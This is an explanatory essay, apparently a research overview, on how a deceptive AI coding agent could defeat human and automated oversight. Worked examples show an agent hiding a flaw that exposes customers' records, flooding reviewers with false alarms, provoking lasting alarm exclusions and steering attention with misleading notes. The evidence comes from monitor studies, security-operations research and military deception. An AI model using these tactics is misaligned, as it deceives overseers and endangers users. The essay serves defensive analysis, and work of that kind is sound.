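# How a deceptive AI could misdirect its overseers' attention, and which checks would catch it

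## What it means to misdirect an overseer's attention

AI agents are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files and submitting finished code. An overseer is a person or automated system that checks an agent's work and can act on what it finds, for instance by blocking a command or sending code back. Agents produce more work than anyone can read carefully, so overseers have to choose where to look. An AI that wants to hide something could try to influence that choice.

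A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies the term to models that exploit a loophole or conceal information to advance a goal they have learned. Its most extreme case is a model with a lasting objective incompatible with human control. According to the guide, studies have not demonstrated such objectives in deployed models, but they have shown models taking harmful actions consistent with them.

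Anthropic's March 2026 engineering report *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons a coding agent might do something dangerous. The agent may go further than the user would approve in trying to help, misjudge how much a command will affect, follow instructions that an outsider planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic had examples of the first two from its own testing, but said at the time that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. There is therefore little direct evidence of how such an agent would treat its overseers, and much of the reasoning about it is borrowed from fields in which people deceive other people.

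### How people and monitors share the checking

A monitor is an automated overseer, usually another AI model, that scores an agent's actions and raises alarms. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code sends only some actions to a monitor. File reads and searches skip it because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder skip it because a person can review them later in the version history. The monitor makes a quick yes-or-no judgement on shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring in a human.

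OpenAI has a similar arrangement for models that work alone for long periods. The trade site IT Brief UK reports that a monitor can pause the session, and the user then reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI explains that a persistent model has more chances to take unwanted actions. Limited internal use of one such model revealed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed.

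Companies have monitors do the first review partly because people do it badly. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. The testers were also working in an artificial project with nothing of their own at stake, so engineers guarding their own systems might do better, though they would have to do much better to match the monitor.

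Finished code often gets no recorded review. Programmers and agents submit it as pull requests, which are bundles of proposed changes that someone can review before they are added to a project. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the more popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of the pull requests that were reviewed, 59% had reviews from AI agents only, so a person took part in reviewing about 16% of the whole set. That figure overstates how much people scrutinized the code, because the human comments counted include one-word approvals and instructions to an AI to fix something. However, the data also miss maintainers who read a change and merge it without comment. Human-written code often goes unreviewed too. In projects that received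 both kinds of work, 29% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of humans'.

The share of projects that merged every agent-written pull request without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Projects that still skipped reviews did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests that maintainers decide what to review by how risky a change looks. That is sensible if the author is honest, but a dishonest author could avoid review by making a change look less risky.

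A check is a careful examination of one piece of work, and it takes enough time or money that overseers can make only a limited number. AI reviewers raise that number but don't remove the limit. Code output per engineer at Anthropic grew 200% in a year, and Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that only 16% of pull requests there used to receive substantive comments. That figure rose to 54% after the company put teams of AI reviewers on nearly every pull request. Each of these reviews takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, and a person still has to give the final approval. Automated review of 10,000 changes would therefore cost $150,000 to $250,000, not counting the time people spend on approval.

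### Concealment, false alarms and misdirection

Suppose an AI coding agent has rewritten the payment system of an online shop. The change touches 60 files, and in one of them the agent has hidden a flaw that would let an outsider read customers' records. A monitor scans the whole change, but a human reviewer has time to read only three files closely.

The agent could rely on concealment, which means hiding wrongdoing without trying to draw attention elsewhere. The flawed file looks like the other files, and the agent's summary is bland. None of this changes where the reviewer thinks the risk lies, and she can use her three checks as she likes. If she picks files at random, she has a one in twenty chance of opening the flawed one, and she must then recognise the flaw.

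A false alarm is an alarm that leads to a check where nothing is wrong, whether the cause is honest error or design. In the false-alarm strategy, the agent causes many of them so that the overseer runs out of checks or trusts alarms less. Here the agent would fill the change with harmless passages that look suspicious. The monitor flags a dozen files, and the reviewer uses her three checks on code that turns out to be sound. She suspects that something may be wrong, but she cannot tell where and has no checks left. If this happens week after week, she may also respond less to later alarms, which is called the cry-wolf effect.

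Misdirection means giving overseers a believable reason to look somewhere other than where the wrongdoing is. For example, the agent might write in its summary that the new login code was difficult and deserves a careful review, even though that code is fine. The reviewer reads it closely, finds careful work and approves the change. She has made as many checks as before, but the agent has in effect chosen where they went, and she is confident that she examined the risky part. Writers on military deception also distinguish between making someone unsure what is true, as the false alarms did, and making them sure of something false, as the note did.

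In practice the categories overlap. A single well-placed false alarm can serve as misdirection because it gives the reviewer a reason to look in a particular place. The false-alarm strategy depends on volume and can work even after the reviewer has learned that most alarms are empty, while misdirection works only if she believes the false lead. Both also need some concealment, because the reviewer may open the file containing the flaw by chance. Unlike concealment alone, both leave traces, either odd passages of code or a written recommendation, that a suspicious overseer can later connect to the agent.

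### Telling deception from honest error

An agent can misdirect a reviewer without meaning to. A clumsy agent may write a dozen odd-looking passages, and an agent that has misjudged the code may recommend the wrong file. The reviewer then loses the same checks as if the agent had intended to mislead. *Position*, a paper by Duan, Pan and colleagues (2026) on AI systems that deceive their developers, defines deception as behaviour that systematically induces false beliefs in ways that serve outcomes other than telling the truth. Learned habits with no clear intent behind them can qualify, since developers end up acting on false beliefs either way. The paper still treats strategic deception as the most serious kind, because a system that deceives in pursuit of a goal may adapt when its overseers change their methods.

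Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use a narrower definition in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to accomplish some outcome, so a model that is merely wrong does not count. Testing a deception detector requires transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, that are reliably labeled as deceptive or not, with examples of both. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, argue that the field lacks such examples.

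One difficulty is telling planned misdirection from a learned habit. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. Its owner forms a false belief, but the dog may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs acts on a view of what the opponent will think and would play differently against someone else. To tell which is happening, an experimenter has to vary what the target seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes with it. The same difficulty arises with AI systems that have learned in training to get past a monitor, because getting past it does not by itself show whether the system planned to do so or acquired a habit that happened to work.

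Role-play also makes deception harder to label, because researchers often elicit it by placing a model in a fictional scene. In one published test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false reassurance, which the test labels as dishonest, but it also described its posture and gaze, as a novelist might. It may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very difficult to convince the model otherwise, so its false statements about itself may have been closer to error than to lying.

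Researchers can look for deceptive intent in the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A stated intention to deceive is generally enough to label a case as deception. But a researcher who relies on this text alone will label every unstated deception as honest, and more capable models may not need to write their plans down. Cases collected from ordinary use are somewhat less artificial than staged tests, but each has more plausible explanations besides deception.

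For the payment system, researchers could help distinguish deception from honest misjudgement by running the agent many times with the flaw in different places, or with no flaw, and seeing whether its recommendation changes. A deceptive agent would direct attention away from the flaw wherever it was, while there is no reason for an honest misjudgement to depend on the flaw's location. A working reviewer has only one change in front of her and doesn't know where the flaw is, or whether there is one, so she has to guard against having her attention drawn away from a flaw without knowing whether the agent is deceptive or mistaken.

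### Why most alarms are false

Even an entirely honest agent would leave its overseers with a problem of arithmetic. A monitor's true-positive rate is the share of bad actions that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of good actions that it flags by mistake. Developers can measure both on test cases. The person who answers the alarms cares about precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and precision depends also on the base rate, the share of all actions that really are bad:

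precision = (true-positive rate × base rate) ÷ [(true-positive rate × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

Take 10,000 actions, one of them bad, and a monitor that catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. On average the actions fall out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Good actions | about 100 | about 9,899 | 9,999 |

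The monitor raises about 100 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. Even if it caught every bad action, that share would still be just under 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%, and cutting the rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 47%.

Axelsson brought the argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He started with a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a test for it that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, for a base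 rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, the staff would face about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and he expected them to stop caring when the alarm went off. He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

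Axelsson assumed his intrusion rate and, with no experiments on security staff to draw on, relied on studies of people who run industrial plants. Later evidence is consistent with his arithmetic. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security operations centre, a team that reviews alarms about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. Only about 0.01% of its daily alerts were linked to a true attack. This is a single site, but its precision was about ninety times lower than in the example above.

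The same constraint applies to monitors of AI agents. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of 52 real overeager ones. If one action in 10,000 were bad, a rate assumed here only for comparison, about 2% of the monitor's blocks would be correct. Anthropic can tolerate these errors because a blocked agent usually just tries another approach. If a person had to review every block, they would see nearly fifty false alarms for each correct one.

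An AI has several ways to lower the chance that its overseer checks its one bad action. Suppose the overseer in the worked case has time for 20 checks and picks them at random from the 101 or so alarms. The overseer then has about an 18% chance of checking the bad action. If the AI provokes another 100 false alarms, the chance falls to 9%. If the AI instead hides the action well enough that the monitor would catch it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to 4%, while the number of alarms looks normal. Misdirection can leave both the false alarm rate and the monitor's catch rate unchanged, because it influences which 20 cases the overseer opens. An overseer who trusted the AI's pointers completely might never reach the bad action. Real overseers rank alarms by apparent seriousness rather than choosing at random, so the exact figures mean little.

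Which of these approaches should an overseer with few checks fear most, and which checks would catch each? One view is that false alarms are the greater danger, because honest ones are already so common that deliberate ones blend in and use up the overseer's limited capacity. Another is that misdirection is more dangerous, because it needs only one believable suggestion about where to look and leaves the overseer satisfied. A third is that drawing attention exposes the deceiver, because every alarm or suggestion gives the overseer evidence about its source, so a capable AI would do better to hide its wrongdoing and keep quiet.

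## The case that false alarms are the greater danger

One reason to think false alarms are the greater danger is that overseers often already have more alarms than they can check. An AI could exploit this just by triggering more alarms, whereas misdirection requires a lead that overseers find convincing. The damage could also outlast the extra alarms, because overworked reviewers come to expect alarms to be false and write rules that silence recurring ones.

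The support for this view comes from research on how organisations defend their computers. That research covers computer attacks, not misaligned AI, and does not compare false alarms with misdirection. Applying its findings to AI oversight assumes that people who review an agent's work run short of time and patience as security staff do, which seems likely. AI reviewers may not tire as people do, but their checks are also limited.

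### More alarms than checks

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed measurement of the load on reviewers. It analyses 115 million alarms raised between 2018 and 2022 by a network monitoring tool at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which has a nine-person security team. The tool raised about 135,000 alarms a day until August 2020, and about 25,000 a day from December 2020, with better-tuned rules. A new system dealt with 45% of those 25,000 automatically, for instance by blocking the address an alarm came from, which left about 13,800 a day for people to handle.

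If all nine spent eight hours every day on alarms alone, they would have about 19 seconds for each one. In *Cutting the Fuse*, Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) estimate from their own experience that a ten-person team can handle about 300 alarms a day. At that rate, the Illinois team could examine about 2% of the alarms left to it. The real share was probably higher, since many alarms repeat and staff can dismiss them in groups, but nine people are unlikely to have looked carefully at more than a small fraction.

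Yang and colleagues also sorted the 14.4 million alarms of the later period by cause:

| Cause | Share of alarms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% | An intruder enters a database through an account with no password |
| Failed attack | 27% | An outside machine scans the network for openings |
| Legitimate activity that matches a rule | 49% | A security firm tests the network at the centre's request |
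| Unknown | 24% | |

The 0.01% that Ndichu and colleagues cite is the share of alarms that came from successful attacks, not an error rate. The failed attacks were also hostile, and in the 49% the rule matched exactly what its writer had told it to match. The figure also depends heavily on one incident, the database intrusion in November 2021, which set off 1,101 of the 1,114 alarms that came from successful attacks. The other two successful attacks of the period set off 13 alarms between them, or about one alarm in a million. In one of them, someone used an internal account to mine bitcoin, which produced a single alarm on a day with almost 25,000.

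The team caught the bitcoin miner through that one alarm. Of the 11 successful attacks known from 2018 to 2022, it detected seven through the network tool. The other four set off no relevant alarm, and the team learned of them from account owners or other sources. No known attack succeeded because staff overlooked its alarm among the others. However, the record includes only attacks that were eventually found. If staff never opened the alarm for an attack, the attack could be missing from the list, and its alarm would be counted in the unknown 24%.

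### How reviewers come to expect false alarms

A reviewer who has time to open an alarm may still not take it seriously. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 security operations centre workers and interviewed 21 at seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised alarms when there had been no security event, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alarms overwhelming.

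The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from a lead analyst describing the alarms at one centre, who added, "but we still have to look at them." One person in the survey said that one in every 100 investigated alarms was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200. Kokulu and colleagues had earlier interviewed staff who did not regard false alarms as a significant problem. Alahmadi and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to what people count as false. Many of the alarms that analysts complained about were benign triggers, which correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation.

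One interviewee's centre protects a company that sells a "drop table", which the interviewee thought was a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale sets off an alarm. The centre cannot switch off the rule without missing real attacks. Detecting the phrase more accurately would not help, because the phrase really is there. Telling a sale from an attack requires knowing what the company sells.

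A coding agent is in much the same position as that company. Its ordinary work includes deleting files, changing permissions and handling passwords, all of which can look like an attack. An agent could probably cause false alarms deliberately without breaking a rule, and reviewers would find an innocent explanation for each one.

The interviews suggest how analysts lose trust in alarms. Vendors and analysts write broad rules to avoid missing new attacks, and these rules fire constantly. An alarm often comes with only a one-sentence description because the vendor keeps the logic behind it secret, so the analyst has to search the raw records to work out what happened. If the records are inconclusive, the analyst may take no action. Analysts start with alarms from the tools they trust, so the other alarms wait longest. Some centres also judge staff by how many cases they close, which rewards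 quick dismissals.

Distrust affects automated defences as well. Most centres avoid letting a tool act on its own alarms, according to Alahmadi and colleagues, because a mistaken block could interrupt the business. At centres that monitor other companies' networks, analysts fear looking incompetent or incurring fines, so they pass doubtful alarms on to the customer, who then has more false alarms to deal with.

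This evidence is based on what people said about their work. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, and five of the seven centres were in the UK. The researchers did not measure whether distrustful analysts missed more attacks, which would take an experiment like those on the cry-wolf effect in other fields.

### Rules that silence recurring alarms

A detection rule repeatedly searches computer records and raises an alarm whenever a record fits a pattern. When a rule raises more alarms than analysts can keep up with, they often narrow it. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket silencing rules and skimming by severity among the ways staff cope with too many alarms, and they warn that both leave blind spots. If a backup program sets off a rule every night, an analyst can add an exclusion, which stops the rule from raising alarms about that program. This takes a minute,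 keeps the rest of the rule working and is usually sensible.

Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined what happens to exclusions after they are added. Organisations keep their own rules secret, so they used SigmaHQ, a public collection to which practitioners from many organisations contribute. Their program compared successive versions of each rule across nine years and 8,234 revisions, and recorded whether the exclusions had grown or shrunk. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower than they began and 37 ended up wider.

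The researchers estimated that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after someone added them. About half of the removals came in the first six months, and three quarters came within a year. Dhananjeyan and U suggest that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises an alarm, and an exclusion stops the alarms that would have prompted a review. They did not test this directly. The rule still fires in other circumstances, so it appears to be working properly.

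One of the rules raises an alarm when a program loads a Windows component that backup software needs and that ransomware also loads just before it encrypts files. Over the years the rule gained 27 exclusions. In April 2026, 24 were still in force, and maintainers had replaced the other three with the same exclusions spelled differently. In October 2022 the rule gained exclusions for everything in the standard program folders, with a comment asking users to substitute the specific programs they run. The broad exclusions were still there three and a half years later, so an organisation that copies the rule without editing it gets no alarm from this rule when a program in those folders loads the component.

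Maintainers do not seem to remove the riskiest exclusions any faster than others. Of the 71 exclusions that narrow the only rule in the collection covering a given attack technique, 63 were still in place. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how long these exclusions and the rest lasted, although with only eight removals they could have missed a moderate difference. They judged that a program with no special privileges could satisfy about 64% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name.

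The figures contain some error. One of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and confirmed 48 of the 58 added exclusions he could decide on. The evidence linking these exclusions to false alarms is reasonably good, because words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appear in 31% of maintainers' notes on added exclusions and in 3% of those on unrelated revisions. A bigger limitation is that SigmaHQ is not a working security centre. Its maintainers respond to complaints from many places, and staff at a particular company may review their own exclusions more or less often. The collection also gains new rules, so its total coverage can grow even while individual rules narrow. A new rule helped at Illinois, where the team missed one case of cryptocurrency mining, wrote a rule for it and caught the next.

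Silencing alarms would matter to an AI's overseers because the effect lasts. Suppose the monitor in the online shop keeps flagging the agent's test files, which contain made-up card numbers, and the developers respond by exempting the test folder. The monitor would then raise no alarm about that folder, even if the agent later put something harmful there. A flood of false alarms that only uses up checks stops working when the alarms stop, but the exemption would remain until somebody thought to question it.

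### The Target breach

Researchers who write about excessive alarms often begin with the American retailer Target. In late 2013, intruders stole about 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the company. The fullest official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff compiled it from press reports and experts' analyses before Target had finished its own investigation.

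According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the intruders stole a refrigeration contractor's login details and entered Target's network on 12 November. On 30 November they installed software to move data out, and they updated it twice around midnight on 2 December. A detection system from the security company FireEye raised urgent alarms each time. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The FireEye system could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but the security team had not allowed it to. Data began leaving the network on 2 December. Company officials testified that they did not know of the breach until the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December.

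A Target spokeswoman confirmed that some of the intruders' activity had reached the security team, which evaluated it and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*. The headline *Target says it ignored early signs of data breach* (2014) goes further than the company's statement, since by its account staff looked at the warning and misjudged it. Several other details, including the urgency of the alarms and the disabled deletion function, come from Bloomberg Businessweek, whose reporters spoke to more than ten former employees and eight people with specific knowledge of the hack, according to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014).

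The explanation that false alarms had worn the team down came from outsiders. Two security consultants told reporters that Target probably received hundreds of such alarms a day, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reported as their belief. In SC Media's *Target did not respond to FireEye security alerts prior to breach*, the head of a security software company said that organisations often grow numb to alarms after too many false ones, but he was describing organisations in general. Senate staff said only that the team might have taken the alarm for a false one if the system raised false alarms frequently, and they gave no count of the alarms the team received.

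Other explanations fit the same facts. The alarm carried only the generic name "malware.binary", and the consultants said that staff tend not to get excited about such an uninformative label. Target may also have given security a low priority. The consultants said that most FireEye customers turn off the deletion function because it sometimes blocks legitimate email and web traffic, but Target's own reason is not on record. If the company's statement is accurate, reviewers did reach the alarm and check it in some way. The breach would then be an example of reviewers dismissing a true alarm, perhaps because they expected it to be false.

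### Floods that nobody planned

Nothing in the Senate staff's account suggests that Target's intruders raised false alarms on purpose. They concealed their activity by disguising their software as a legitimate product and sending the data out during busy shopping hours. Any false alarms that made the team less attentive were already there. Most of the evidence for this view has the same weakness, because it describes floods of alarms that were accidental or a side effect of something else.

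Failures in the centre's own logging system produced about 2.6 million of the Illinois alarms, and outside firms hired to test its security produced 2.7 million. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented. Real attackers also caused millions of alarms, but mostly by scanning for a way in, and there is no sign that they wanted to distract anyone.

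A case at the retailer Neiman Marcus comes closer to an intruder flooding staff with alarms. The blogger Dissent (2014), in *Target ignored its own warning system*, recalled that the Neiman Marcus hackers had set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff took to be false. The account is second-hand, and the alarms were real. The hackers may have set them off through carelessness and been lucky that staff dismissed them.

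A deliberate false alarm takes as long to check as an accidental one, so if accidental alarms can overwhelm a team, deliberate ones can too. The Illinois figures show that outsiders can push the volume up. An exceptional peak in 2018 came from a network of hijacked machines scanning for new victims, and another in 2022 came partly from scans for a newly announced software flaw. An AI agent would have one advantage over those outsiders, because its legitimate work would let it attach an innocent explanation to each alarm. But it would be easier to stop, because an agent usually works under an account that its overseers know and can suspend, whereas the attacks that the Illinois system blocked came from about 721,000 addresses, most of them active for a single day.

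The accidental origin of the floods does weaken the view, because an attacker gains little by adding false alarms when accidental ones already provide plenty of cover. If reviewers choose alarms at random, an attacker must double the total to halve the chance that they open a particular one. At Illinois this would have taken almost 14,000 extra alarms a day, not counting those the system handled automatically. In the earlier example of a monitor with about 100 alarms, another 100 were enough. Deliberate false alarms would therefore do most harm to overseers who have few accidental ones, who are not the overseers security researchers have mainly studied.

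This objection applies less to silencing, which does not depend on doubling anything. A modest number of alarms of the same kind may be enough to make someone add an exclusion, and the SigmaHQ record suggests that most exclusions then last for years. But Dhananjeyan and U observed no attackers, so their study cannot show whether anyone has deliberately provoked an exclusion and then exploited it.

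## The case that misdirection is the greater danger

People who plan military deceptions generally prefer an enemy who is confident and wrong to one who is confused. A confused commander may guess right or hold troops in reserve until he knows more, while one who is sure of the wrong answer sends his troops to the wrong place and sees no reason to hold any back. If overseers of AI behave the same way, a convincing pointer to the wrong file could do more harm than many false alarms.

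The evidence for this view comes from wars, mostly the Second World War, and from manuals and studies based on them. None of it concerns AI oversight, but a commander, like a code reviewer, cannot cover everything at once.

### Two types of deception

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study for the CIA, defines deception as deliberately misrepresenting reality to gain a competitive advantage. To succeed, the deceiver has to shape what the target believes, change what the target does as a result, and benefit from that change. People often call a deception successful when it has only shaped the target's beliefs. In the online shop, an agent that persuades the reviewer that the login code is risky gains nothing if she still spends her three checks on other files.

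The study distinguishes two types of deception by their effect on the target. Ambiguity-increasing (A-type) deception presents several plausible possibilities so that the target doesn't know which to believe. The target may delay a decision while waiting for more information, or spread its forces thinly to cover every possibility. Ambiguity-decreasing (misleading, or M-type) deception makes one wrong possibility so attractive that the target concentrates its forces there.

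Germany's surprise attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 is an unusually strong example of the second type. The Germans could not hide their build-up along the border, so they made it look like an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain. Stalin already expected Germany to issue an ultimatum before any attack, and the deception built on that expectation. Dozens of clues to the real plan reached the Soviets, but Stalin apparently explained them away as Allied provocations.

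The false-alarm strategy mostly resembles A-type deception, because it gives overseers many possible problems to worry about and no way to tell which one matters. But it can also work on a reviewer who is not confused and only lacks the time to investigate every alarm. If repeated false alarms convince her that alarms mean nothing, she has become certain of something false, which is the M-type effect.

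Misdirection mostly resembles M-type deception, although a reviewer can follow a recommendation without being sure it is right. M-type deception is also broader, since it includes cases like Stalin's false belief that no attack was coming, whereas misdirection sends the overseer to look somewhere else. Military writers sometimes divide the types differently. The U.S. Army field manual *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) classes drawing attention from one set of activities to another as ambiguity-increasing deception.

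Each type can also turn into the other. Daniel and colleagues found that the change is usually from M-type to A-type, because a target that resists the false story may still become less sure of the true one. This is an advantage of misdirection for the deceiver, since even a partial failure can help. They also expected pure cases to be rare, because prudent commanders seldom rely entirely on one prediction.

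### What certainty is worth to an attacker

*Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore* (1980), a CIA research paper whose maxims the U.S. Army reproduces in its manual, gives a simple calculation that shows why planners value certainty. An attacker can strike one of two places, and the defender can protect only one. The attack succeeds if it falls on the undefended place. If the defender has no idea which place to protect, the attacker has a 50% chance of success.

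Now suppose the attacker makes a third place look like a possible target. The defender can still protect only one, so the attacker's chance rises to two thirds. With *n* believable places, the defender picks the right one with probability 1/*n*, which gives:

chance of a successful attack = 1 − 1/*n*

Four places give the attacker 75%, and ten give 90%. Each new place adds less than the one before. Going from two to three adds about 17 percentage points, while going from nine to ten adds about one. The options must also be believable individually and together, so an attacker cannot keep inventing them indefinitely.

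If the attacker instead convinces the defender that the attack will come at a specific wrong place, the attack always succeeds. The advantage over confusion is 1/*n*, so it shrinks as the number of plausible places grows. The defender in this example guesses blindly when confused and commits everything when convinced, but real defenders seldom do either.

The same reasoning applies to the payment system if the reviewer has some skill. Suppose that six of the 60 files look suspicious to her, including the flawed one, and that she picks her three checks from those six at random. She has a 50% chance of opening the flawed file. If the agent makes six more files, all harmless, look equally suspicious, her chance falls to 25%.

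The agent could instead write a note that recommends three harmless files. If she follows it, her chance of opening the flawed file is zero, and if she ignores it, her chance stays at 50%. The note therefore lowers her chance more than the six extra files do if she is more likely than not to follow it. If she is 90% likely to follow it, her overall chance of opening the flawed file is 5%. To get the same result with false alarms, the agent would have to make all 60 files look suspicious.

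However, the note has to use up all of her checks. If the agent recommends only one harmless file, she has two checks left for her six suspects and still opens the flawed file a third of the time. And if she had no idea where to look, she would have only a 5% chance of finding the flawed file even without deception, so misdirection could help the agent very little. The strategy is therefore most useful against overseers who are good at guessing where to look.

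The calculation also leaves out what happens when the overseer hesitates. In war, a confused defender who waits often helps the attacker, because the attack goes ahead regardless. But a code reviewer who faces 60 suspicious files can refuse to approve the change, ask a colleague for help or tell the agent to start again. Confusion may be less useful against an overseer whose approval the agent needs, which strengthens the case that misdirection is the greater danger. An agent that acts without waiting for approval is more like the attacker in war, because its work continues while the overseer decides what to look at.

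### Magruder's principle

To misdirect someone, the deceiver has to know what the target will believe. The usual advice is to find out what the target already believes and encourage it, because reinforcing a belief is generally easier than changing it. Deception planners call this Magruder's principle, after the Confederate general John Magruder, who faced George McClellan's Union army as it advanced on Richmond in 1862. McClellan believed that the force in front of him was larger than it was, and Magruder encouraged the mistake.

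The 1980 CIA paper tested this against a historical database that included both large campaigns and smaller engagements:

| The deception | Cases | Attacker achieved surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Matched what the target expected | 110 | 106 (96%) |
| Went against what the target expected | 21 | 17 (81%) |

The difference is in the direction that Magruder's principle predicts, but it depends on four failures in each group. If two of the four failures among deceptions that went against expectations had been successes, that group's success rate would have been 90%. Most of the deceptions in that group worked anyway. Planners evidently preferred to match expectations, since 110 of the 131 cases did, and perhaps saved the other method for situations that differed in other respects too.

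These figures have other weaknesses. Historians are more likely to hear about a deception that worked than one the enemy ignored, so both rates are probably too high. Anyone who classifies old battles knows how they ended, which could influence their judgement of what the loser expected. A side can also achieve surprise and still lose. Most importantly here, the table compares two ways of making a deception believable. It doesn't show whether A-type or M-type deception works better, since a false alarm can match the target's expectations too.

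Psychology offers some independent support. Richards Heuer, one of the contributors to Daniel and colleagues' study, argued that preconceptions influence perception so strongly that deceptions built on them are extremely hard to escape. In his view, even a target who has been warned about deception tends to favour the first explanation that came to mind and to trust incomplete evidence because it is consistent.

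People can also suspect the wrong evidence. Daniel and colleagues describe a survey of ten windfalls, cases in which someone appeared to obtain valuable information about the enemy's plans by luck. Five were genuine and five were plants. The recipients believed all five plants and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as too good to be true. Ten cases are very few, but they suggest that knowing about misdirection will not necessarily make an overseer better at recognising it. She might distrust an honest agent's warning and accept a dishonest agent's more carefully prepared one.

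If Magruder's principle carries over to code review, the most effective note would point to code that reviewers already consider risky, because the agent would not have to persuade them of anything new. Login code is an obvious candidate. Most programmers know that mistakes there are serious, so advice to read it closely sounds sensible, and usually is.

### The Normandy landings

By 1944 the Germans knew that the Allies would try to invade western Europe, but not where or when. A landing force is vulnerable until it has secured a beachhead, so the Allies needed to keep German reserves away from the Normandy coast before the landing and for some time afterwards. They used the two types of deception together.

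Plan Bodyguard, the overall scheme, included many A-type deceptions. The Allies threatened to invade Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean. The Germans found some of these threats more plausible than others but had to consider them all. The threats contributed to Hitler's decision to keep forces in Norway and the Balkans that he needed in France.

Fortitude South was the M-type part. It presented the Normandy landing as a preliminary to a much larger invasion at the Pas de Calais, the part of the French coast nearest England. The Allies simulated troop concentrations in south-east England and supported the story with agents' reports, rumours and bombing. According to the U.S. Army, the Allies had learned from reconnaissance and intercepted communications that Hitler and his senior advisers already thought Calais the most likely landing site. Calais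 offered a shorter crossing and better air cover, and an attack there would have been the reverse of Germany's 1940 plan to invade England.

The Germans also kept believing the story after the landing, because the Allies had presented Normandy as only the first step. For six weeks after D-Day, powerful German forces stayed near Calais to repel an invasion that never came. A reviewer who found a small flaw in the login code might likewise take it as confirmation that the agent had sent her to the right place.

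Even so, Daniel and colleagues judge that, just before D-Day, Fortitude South was only about three quarters of the way from complete confusion to complete misdirection. Hitler and most of his generals were quite sure that the main attack would come at Calais, but they still spread some forces along the coast from Belgium to Cherbourg.

Nobody can say how much the deception contributed to the result, because the Germans expected a landing at Calais before the Allies encouraged that belief, and might have kept their forces there anyway. Daniel and colleagues see this as a general difficulty. Reinforcing an existing belief is the most recommended method of misdirection, but it is also one of the hardest to evaluate, because it leaves few signs of its effect and commanders rarely record how much weight they gave each reason for a decision.

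### The raid on Peenemünde

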